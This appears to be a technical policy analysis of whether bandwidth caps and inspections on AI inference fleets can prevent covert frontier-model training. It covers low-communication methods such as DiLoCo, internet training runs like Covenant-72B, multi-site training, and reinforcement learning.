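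The skeptics' evidence is a bigger problem for loose caps. At 1 Gb/s, a rack in Lucid Computing's design would have a faster connection than the machines in some existing distributed training runs. The design relies on the model being too large for one rack, so that activations have to cross the capped link for every token. Better compression, or models that pass less data between layers, would weaken that protection. So would a way to combine many small, separately trained models into one as good as a frontier model, though Lucid Computing knows of no published method. The company presents its design as a deterrent for the short to medium term, which seems about right.

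Caps could also lose their value even if distributed training does not improve. Scher and Thiergart point out that developers might come to use most of their computation to generate data with existing models and only a little to update weights. Reinforcement learning already works largely this way. A capped pod could generate such data at full speed, and the operator would need fast connections only for the much smaller task of updating the weights.

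### Models that fit inside one pod

A cap does not stop training entirely inside a pod. At eight bytes per weight, the GPU memory in Lucid Computing's rack could hold the data structures needed to train a model with about 1.7 trillion weights. Time would be the main obstacle, since the rack's 72 B200s would need about 18 years to train Llama 3.1 405B. But they could train a model with 8 billion weights on the same amount of text in a little over four months, or fine-tune much larger models. Lucid Computing explicitly leaves these uses, along with reinforcement learning inside a pod, to a later system that would record traffic and repeat some of the work.

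The size of the pod therefore matters as much as the cap. An operator with Google's 9,000-chip TPU pods would first have to divide them into much smaller groups by restricting the direct links between chips.

Several pods might also be used together to train a model that fits inside each of them. Lucid Computing expects its cap and router to make this inefficient, but its calculations cover only models too large for one pod. Scher and Thiergart estimate that low-communication training of Llama 3.1 405B needs 13.1 MB/s per pod, about a tenth of what Lucid Computing's cap allows. The bandwidth cap alone would probably not prevent such training.

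## Whether an inference fleet can be turned to frontier training

A bandwidth cap is worth imposing only if the operator could otherwise use its inference fleet for training. That depends mainly on the network between the racks. Some fleets serve customers on a fabric fast enough for training, and their operators can switch to training in minutes. In other fleets, only the frontend network joins the racks. Those operators would have less memory in each group of fast-linked chips and would need longer to synchronize the groups, but without a cap neither problem looks serious enough to prevent frontier training.

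### Fleets that already have a training network

DeepSeek has given the clearest public account of switching servers between inference and training. In a statement from early 2025, reproduced in Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism*, the company said it used all its servers for inference at busy times of day and moved some to research and training at night, when demand fell. On the day it described, inference occupied an average of about 227 servers, or roughly 1,800 GPUs, compared with the 2,048 GPUs it had used to train V3.

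The company did not have to rewire anything. Its serving units already needed InfiniBand between servers, and it used the same type of GPU, and mostly the same number formats, for serving as for training. Loading a saved training run is also quick, because the data for one 72-GPU rack can't exceed its 13.5 terabytes of GPU memory, which a 1 Tb/s link could deliver in under two minutes. An inspector who visited in the afternoon would have seen only a company serving its customers, so checks on such a fleet have to continue through the night.

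*Google Explores Distributed AI Training* (Miller, 2026) reports that Google is researching how to train models on idle capacity across its data centers. Also in 2026, the developer of the Beam model used the same kind of rack for pretraining and for its core inference capacity. When Anthropic delayed pretraining that would have started in November, it presumably freed accelerators for customers and experiments.

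Training only at night requires a much larger fleet. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* implies that Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train. A rack of 72 Blackwell GPUs can perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁷ 16-bit operations per second. At 34 percent utilization, repeating that run in 100 days would take

5 × 10²⁶ ÷ (1.6 × 10¹⁷ × 0.34 × 8.6 × 10⁶ s) ≈ 1,070 racks.

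If the operator could spare only a third of its racks for eight hours a night, it would need nine times as many, or about 9,600. At Microsoft's rack density, those racks would draw about 1.3 gigawatts. That is more than any single site in Epoch AI's database has, but the largest operators probably have that much across several sites.

### How large a model one rack can train

Suppose instead that a fleet consists of 72-GPU racks with no backend network between them. Lucid Computing estimates that one such rack can serve a model with 6 trillion weights. Training needs much more memory for each weight. A common arrangement uses 16 bytes: two for the weight, two for its gradient, four for a more precise copy of the weight and eight for two running averages that the optimizer keeps. The rack can then hold

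13.5 × 10¹² ÷ 16 ≈ 0.84 trillion weights.

Activations also take up memory, so the practical limit for training on one rack is around 0.8 trillion weights. Lucid Computing's figure of 1.7 trillion assumes eight bytes per weight. One rack can therefore serve a model more than seven times the size of the largest model it can train on its own.

People who train models over the internet face the same limit. Macrocosmos' *Orion-100B* points out that if every participant holds the whole model, the participant with the least memory limits the model's size.

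An operator with many racks can split the model among them if the network can carry the activations. In Lucid Computing's example of a model with 60 trillion weights on 36 racks, each rack had to receive 27.5 GB/s, or 220 Gb/s. An Nvidia rack has 36 frontend network cards. Assuming each card runs at 200 Gb/s, the rack has 7.2 Tb/s, over 30 times as much as it needs. The memory limit on what a single rack can train therefore does not apply to the whole fleet.

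### How long synchronization takes

Copies of a model also have to combine their gradients. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training*, show that each copy must receive about two numbers for every weight. In the usual method, one of these is a partial sum on its way to the total, and the other is the finished total coming back. Switches that do the adding themselves can roughly halve this. Without them, the time for one synchronization is

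t = 2 × b × P ÷ B,

where b is the number of bytes per value, P the number of weights and B the bandwidth of each rack in bytes per second. For 0.8 trillion weights at one byte each, a rack has to receive 1.6 terabytes.

The table compares three networks. The middle row uses Cisco's design for larger clusters, in which each GPU has about 9 Gb/s of frontend bandwidth to the rest of the site. The last two columns assume that a training step takes 10 seconds and that the GPUs stop computing while they synchronize.

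| Bandwidth per rack | Time to synchronize | Share of time computing, synchronizing every step | Share of time computing, synchronizing every 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.2 Tb/s, the assumed frontend | about 2 s | 85% | over 99% |
| 675 Gb/s, Cisco's frontend between units | 19 s | 35% | 98% |
| 1 Gb/s, Lucid Computing's cap | 12,800 s | 0.1% | 7% |

On the fastest of these networks, the operator could train in the ordinary way and lose about 15 percent of its computing time, or less if it overlapped communication with computation. A larger model would not change this loss much, because the operator would split the model among racks and each rack would synchronize only its own part. The memory limit keeps that part from being much larger than 0.8 trillion weights.

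A real frontend network would probably perform worse than the table suggests. It also carries customers' requests and storage traffic, and its switches may not let every rack send at full speed at once. But the operator has a large margin, especially if it synchronizes less often.

### DiLoCo and its successors

DiLoCo, the best-known low-communication method, divides training into inner and outer steps. Each copy of the model starts from the same weights and trains alone on its own data for H inner steps. It then subtracts its new weights from the old ones. The copies average these differences, and a second optimizer treats the average as a gradient and updates the shared weights. All copies start again from the updated weights. The second optimizer uses momentum, so each update partly follows the direction of earlier ones, which works much better than averaging the weights.

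Synchronizing copies of a model every H training steps, instead of every step, reduces total traffic by a factor of H, but each synchronization still sends updates for all the weights at once. Streaming DiLoCo divides the weights into fragments and synchronizes them at different times, which spreads the traffic more evenly. The copies also keep training while a fragment is in transit.

The copies still have to synchronize at the same time, however, so one slow copy can hold up the rest. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), from Google DeepMind and Google Research, describes a method that removes this requirement. Groups of chips called learners each train a copy at their own pace and send fragments of it to a central program, the syncer, which runs on ordinary processors. The syncer waits for a minimum number of learners, which was one in most of the experiments,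 and then for a short grace period for others. It leaves out any learner that misses the round, gives more weight to those that have processed more tokens, and sends the updated fragment back.

This feature matters for an inference fleet because a learner that goes back to serving customers affects the run in the same way as one that breaks down. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* reports a test that resembles DeepSeek's use of its chips at night. Four learners trained a model with 2 billion weights, and 12 more joined intermittently and were available for half of the computation. Training took 62 percent as long as with four learners throughout, which is about the shortest time possible with the extra chips, and the model was equally good. Conventional training with the same extra chips took 80 percent as long. When fewer chips were added, conventional training took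 longer than with no extra chips, partly because new chips had to wait for a copy of the model.

Decoupled DiLoCo needs far less bandwidth than conventional training. In a simulation with 5 billion weights, one-second steps and eight data centers, conventional training needed 198 Gb/s to keep the chips computing 95 percent of the time. Decoupled DiLoCo needed 3.3 Gb/s, or 0.84 Gb/s with four-bit values. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) also reports training a model with 12 billion weights across four regions of the United States over links of 2 to 5 Gb/s. This was more than 20 times faster than conventional training over the same links, though the paper calls the comparison "somewhat contrived" because a company planning a large run would reserve more bandwidth.

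A 1 Gb/s cap would still slow training. With 100 steps between synchronizations, copies of a model with 0.8 trillion weights would compute for 1,000 seconds and then take 12,800 seconds to synchronize. Continuing to train during the exchange would raise the share of time spent computing only from 7 to 8 percent. To raise it much further, the copies would have to go much longer between exchanges or heavily compress the data they send.

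### What copies lose by training apart

Synchronizing less often wastes some of the training. Copies that train separately on different data move in different directions, so their updates partly cancel out when combined. Decoupled DiLoCo found that the copies' updates were almost at right angles to each other. The average of M updates of equal length at right angles is shorter than each one by a factor of √M, so the average of 16 is only a quarter as long. Decoupled DiLoCo therefore averaged the lengths and directions separately, which helped considerably with 16 copies.

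In tests of models with 2 billion weights, going from eight learners to 16 still lowered the average score on image benchmarks from 37.6 to 33.6 percent, though the average on text benchmarks stayed at about 54 percent. Scores did not clearly decline between two and eight learners. Using eight learners also seems to work well for larger models, since one with 9 billion weights scored 68.0 percent on text, compared with 67.8 percent for conventional training.

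*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) estimates that this divergence is the largest loss in most of the distributed runs it models. But the experiments behind the estimate used no more than 16 copies and 16 billion weights per model. A fleet of 1,000 isolated racks, each training its own copy, would go far beyond that evidence.

An operator without a cap would need fewer copies, because the racks at one site could synchronize at every step over the frontend network and act as a single learner. Five sites would then make five learners, well within the range where tests show little loss. If the sites exchanged 0.8 trillion weights every 100 steps over 100 Gb/s links, each exchange would take about two minutes and follow 17 minutes of computing.

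Compressing updates, by rounding the numbers or sending only the largest ones, causes another loss. When the Decoupled DiLoCo team rounded updates to four bits, the model's error on held-out data rose by 0.09 percent, but at two bits it rose by 32 percent. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* describes one remedy, error feedback, in which each copy of the model stores the difference between what it computed and what it sent, and includes it in later updates.

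### The largest runs so far

Error feedback helped make it possible to train Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion weights, over the internet (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, *Covenant-72B*, 2026). Volunteers could join or leave as they liked, but each needed at least eight B200 GPUs. Up to 20 participants contributed to each round, with an average of 16.9, and at least 70 took part at some point.

In each round, participants trained for 30 steps over 20 minutes, then each sent only the 64 largest values in every block of 4,096, rounded to two bits. Recording each value's position took another 12 bits, so the total was about 0.22 bits per weight, 146 times less than uncompressed 32-bit values. The exchange took 70 seconds on average, so the GPUs were computing about 94.5 percent of the time.

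Lidin and colleagues report that participants had at most 500 Mb/s of download bandwidth and 110 Mb/s of upload bandwidth, which does not quite fit the other figures. At 110 Mb/s, uploading one compressed update of about 2 gigabytes would take about 145 seconds. The limits may have applied to each GPU, or the connections may have been faster than stated. Either way, the connections were far slower than any data center network.

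The resulting model was respectable but dated. It scored 67.1 percent on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Meta's Llama 2 70B, released in 2023 and trained on nearly twice as many tokens, scored 65.6 percent but did better on several other tests. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark wrote in his newsletter (*ImportAI 449*) that users would have been pleased with the model in 2023 or 2024.

The table compares the main internet runs with two data center runs. The number of operations is six times the weights times the tokens, except for Grok 4.

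| Model | Weights | Training tokens | Operations | Trained over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | Internet |
| Psyche Consilience | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ | Internet |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | Internet |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | Data center network |
| Grok 4 | Not public | Not public | about 5 × 10²⁶ | Data center network |

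Training Covenant-72B took about one eightieth as much computation as training Llama 3.1 405B and about one thousandth as much as training Grok 4. Import AI (2026) had reported the same thousandfold gap in January, citing an Epoch AI study of earlier runs. Frontier models have presumably grown since Grok 4, so the gap may now be wider.

In May 2026, Covenant-72B was still the largest published run based on DiLoCo, according to Rahman. Other projects have used more weights, but the number of weights alone is a poor measure of how much training they did. Macrocosmos describes Orion-100B as distributed pretraining at the scale of 100 billion weights. 0G's *DiLoCoX 107B Decentralized AI Training* describes a method that its developers demonstrated with 107 billion weights in June 2025, and presents it as a general framework rather than a finished model. BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the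 Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026) reported in April that the network behind Covenant-72B was planning a model with a trillion weights.

These runs are small mainly because the participants had few chips. Covenant-72B used somewhat more than 160 GPUs at a time, while OpenAI has pretrained on 50,000. A company with a large inference fleet would not have this shortage. Training runs over the internet therefore show that slow connections can work at moderate scale, but not how much a large operator could achieve.

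This kind of compression also scales poorly to a capped fleet. At 0.22 bits per weight, a rack's update for 0.8 trillion weights would be 22 gigabytes, which a 1 Gb/s link could send in three minutes. But each Covenant participant downloads all the selected updates, so its traffic grows with the number selected. With 1,000 racks, each would have to download 22 terabytes per exchange, which would take two days. A central program could combine the updates first, but the random routing in Lucid Computing's design is meant to obstruct such exchanges.

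### Ten gigawatts across 23 sites

Operators with fast private links between sites can train across them without low-communication methods. Google trained Gemini 2.5 across several nearby buildings, combining gradients at every step. Epoch AI has studied a hypothetical 10-gigawatt training run across the eastern United States to see how far this approach could go.

The plan uses 23 sites next to gas power plants with spare capacity of 300 to 800 megawatts each. A 4,800-kilometer fiber network joins the sites in a ring. Together they train a model with 72 trillion weights, 4 trillion of which are used for each token, on 2,000 trillion tokens. The training requires 5 × 10²⁸ operations and takes about 100 days.

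The main question is whether the sites can exchange gradients quickly enough. Epoch AI estimates that the run could use batches of 1.1 billion tokens, which means about 1.8 million steps of 4.8 seconds each. To limit the delay to 5 percent, each exchange has to finish in about a quarter of a second. Light needs 24 milliseconds to travel the length of the fiber. Links of 6 petabits per second between neighboring sites could send the gradients in another

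72 × 10¹² × 16 bits ÷ (6 × 10¹⁵ bits per second) ≈ 0.19 s,

so the exchange would just fit. Epoch AI puts the cost of the network at $410 million, of which $290 million is for laying fiber, and the total is less than 1 percent of the cost of building the data centers.

The estimate depends heavily on batch size, which Epoch AI extrapolated from smaller experiments. The largest batch DeepSeek used for V3 was only 63 million tokens. With batches of that size, a step would take less than 0.3 seconds, and waiting for each exchange would lengthen the run by about 80 percent. Epoch AI also assumes that engineers have solved the problems of coordinating chips within each site. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculated in 2024 that moving data between chips would start to reduce efficiency at around 10²⁸ operations in a three-month run, a fifth of the size of this one.

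Epoch AI concludes that a training run spread across many sites is technically feasible, but that companies would prefer a single large campus if they could find enough power. Using many smaller sites requires more permits and engineering, and adds more links that can fail. An operator whose inference fleet already occupies many sites has done most of that work, so it would mainly need to improve the links. Meta's links between regions, at 16 to 48 petabits per second, are already faster than those in Epoch AI's plan.

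### When the hardware itself is undeclared

Inspectors at least know where a declared inference fleet is. Rahman concludes that developers could exceed every existing or proposed limit on training computation by spreading training over small sites that no regulator knows about, though this would cost much more than training in one cluster.

Rahman recommends a chip register that also checks the chips' locations, rewards for whistleblowers, inspections at short notice, and a reporting threshold based on memory as well as computing power. He proposed the memory threshold, 1,280 gigabytes, as an amendment to the draft treaty because the version he examined defined a reportable cluster by computing power alone. A group of chips with little memory can hold only a small model, so a developer would have to train a worse model or connect many more groups. Each additional site needs equipment and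 staff, so investigators would have more purchases to trace and more people might report the project.

Some of these measures have precedents. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the resulting penalties, and Rahman reports that the Senate has passed a bill to reward reports of illegal chip exports. The United States and Russia inspected each other's nuclear sites at short notice for more than a decade. Rahman expects whistleblower schemes to be effective against companies but much less so against states, and rates the other three measures as moderately effective against states.

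Rahman does not recommend capping the bandwidth of ordinary internet connections, which too many households and businesses use for anyone to police. Sarbakysh and Moskvin note that they are studying a different case, in which inspectors restrict the network inside a known facility to far below its normal speed.

Whistleblowers and surprise inspections look most useful for a declared inference fleet. A chip register would confirm that the accelerators had not moved, but it would not show that the operator had switched them to training, which the engineers who took thousands of racks away from customers would know.

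### Reinforcement learning on an inference fleet

Reinforcement learning suits an inference fleet much better than pretraining does. Most of the GPUs run the current model on many tasks and send back its attempts, called rollouts. A smaller group of GPUs scores or collects the rollouts, computes gradients and updates the weights. Only this smaller group has to synchronize at every step, and the operator can put it in an ordinary training cluster.

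The racks that generate rollouts need little bandwidth. At the output in Cankaya's example of an inference unit, 72 GPUs would produce about 108,000 tokens per second. At four bytes per token, that is

108,000 × 4 × 8 ≈ 3.5 Mb/s,

less than 1 percent of Lucid Computing's cap. The racks also need new weights from time to time. For a model with 0.8 trillion weights at one byte each, an update would take about a second over the assumed 7.2 Tb/s frontend and 1.8 hours at 1 Gb/s. Under the cap, the rollouts would therefore come from a slightly outdated model. That would make training less efficient, but perhaps not by much if each task took the model an hour or more anyway.

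Public evidence on how much training computation goes to reinforcement learning is thin. Epoch AI expects that much of the computing power in a 10-gigawatt cluster would in practice go to rollouts and synthetic data, which are easier to spread over many sites than pretraining, but does not give a percentage. The Beam developer's figures offer one comparison. At its full size of about 10,500 GPUs, the reinforcement learning campaign would have matched the 22 days of pretraining on 6,144 GPUs after

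6,144 × 22 ÷ 10,500 ≈ 13 days.

If roughly four-fifths of those GPUs were generating rollouts, a developer could move most of such a campaign to an inference fleet. The developer would still have to start from a pretrained model, so a ban on pretraining would limit what they could achieve. But a rule that counted only the GPUs updating weights would miss most of the computation.

An inspector might recognize reinforcement learning on an inference fleet by how often the weights change. A commercial service may keep the same model for weeks, whereas reinforcement learning has to send new weights to every rack, perhaps every few hours. Each transfer would send hundreds of gigabytes into the racks, which makes it easy to distinguish from customers' prompts. If every rack could load weights only from a server that the verifier trusts, as Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest, the verifier could refuse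 the updated weights.
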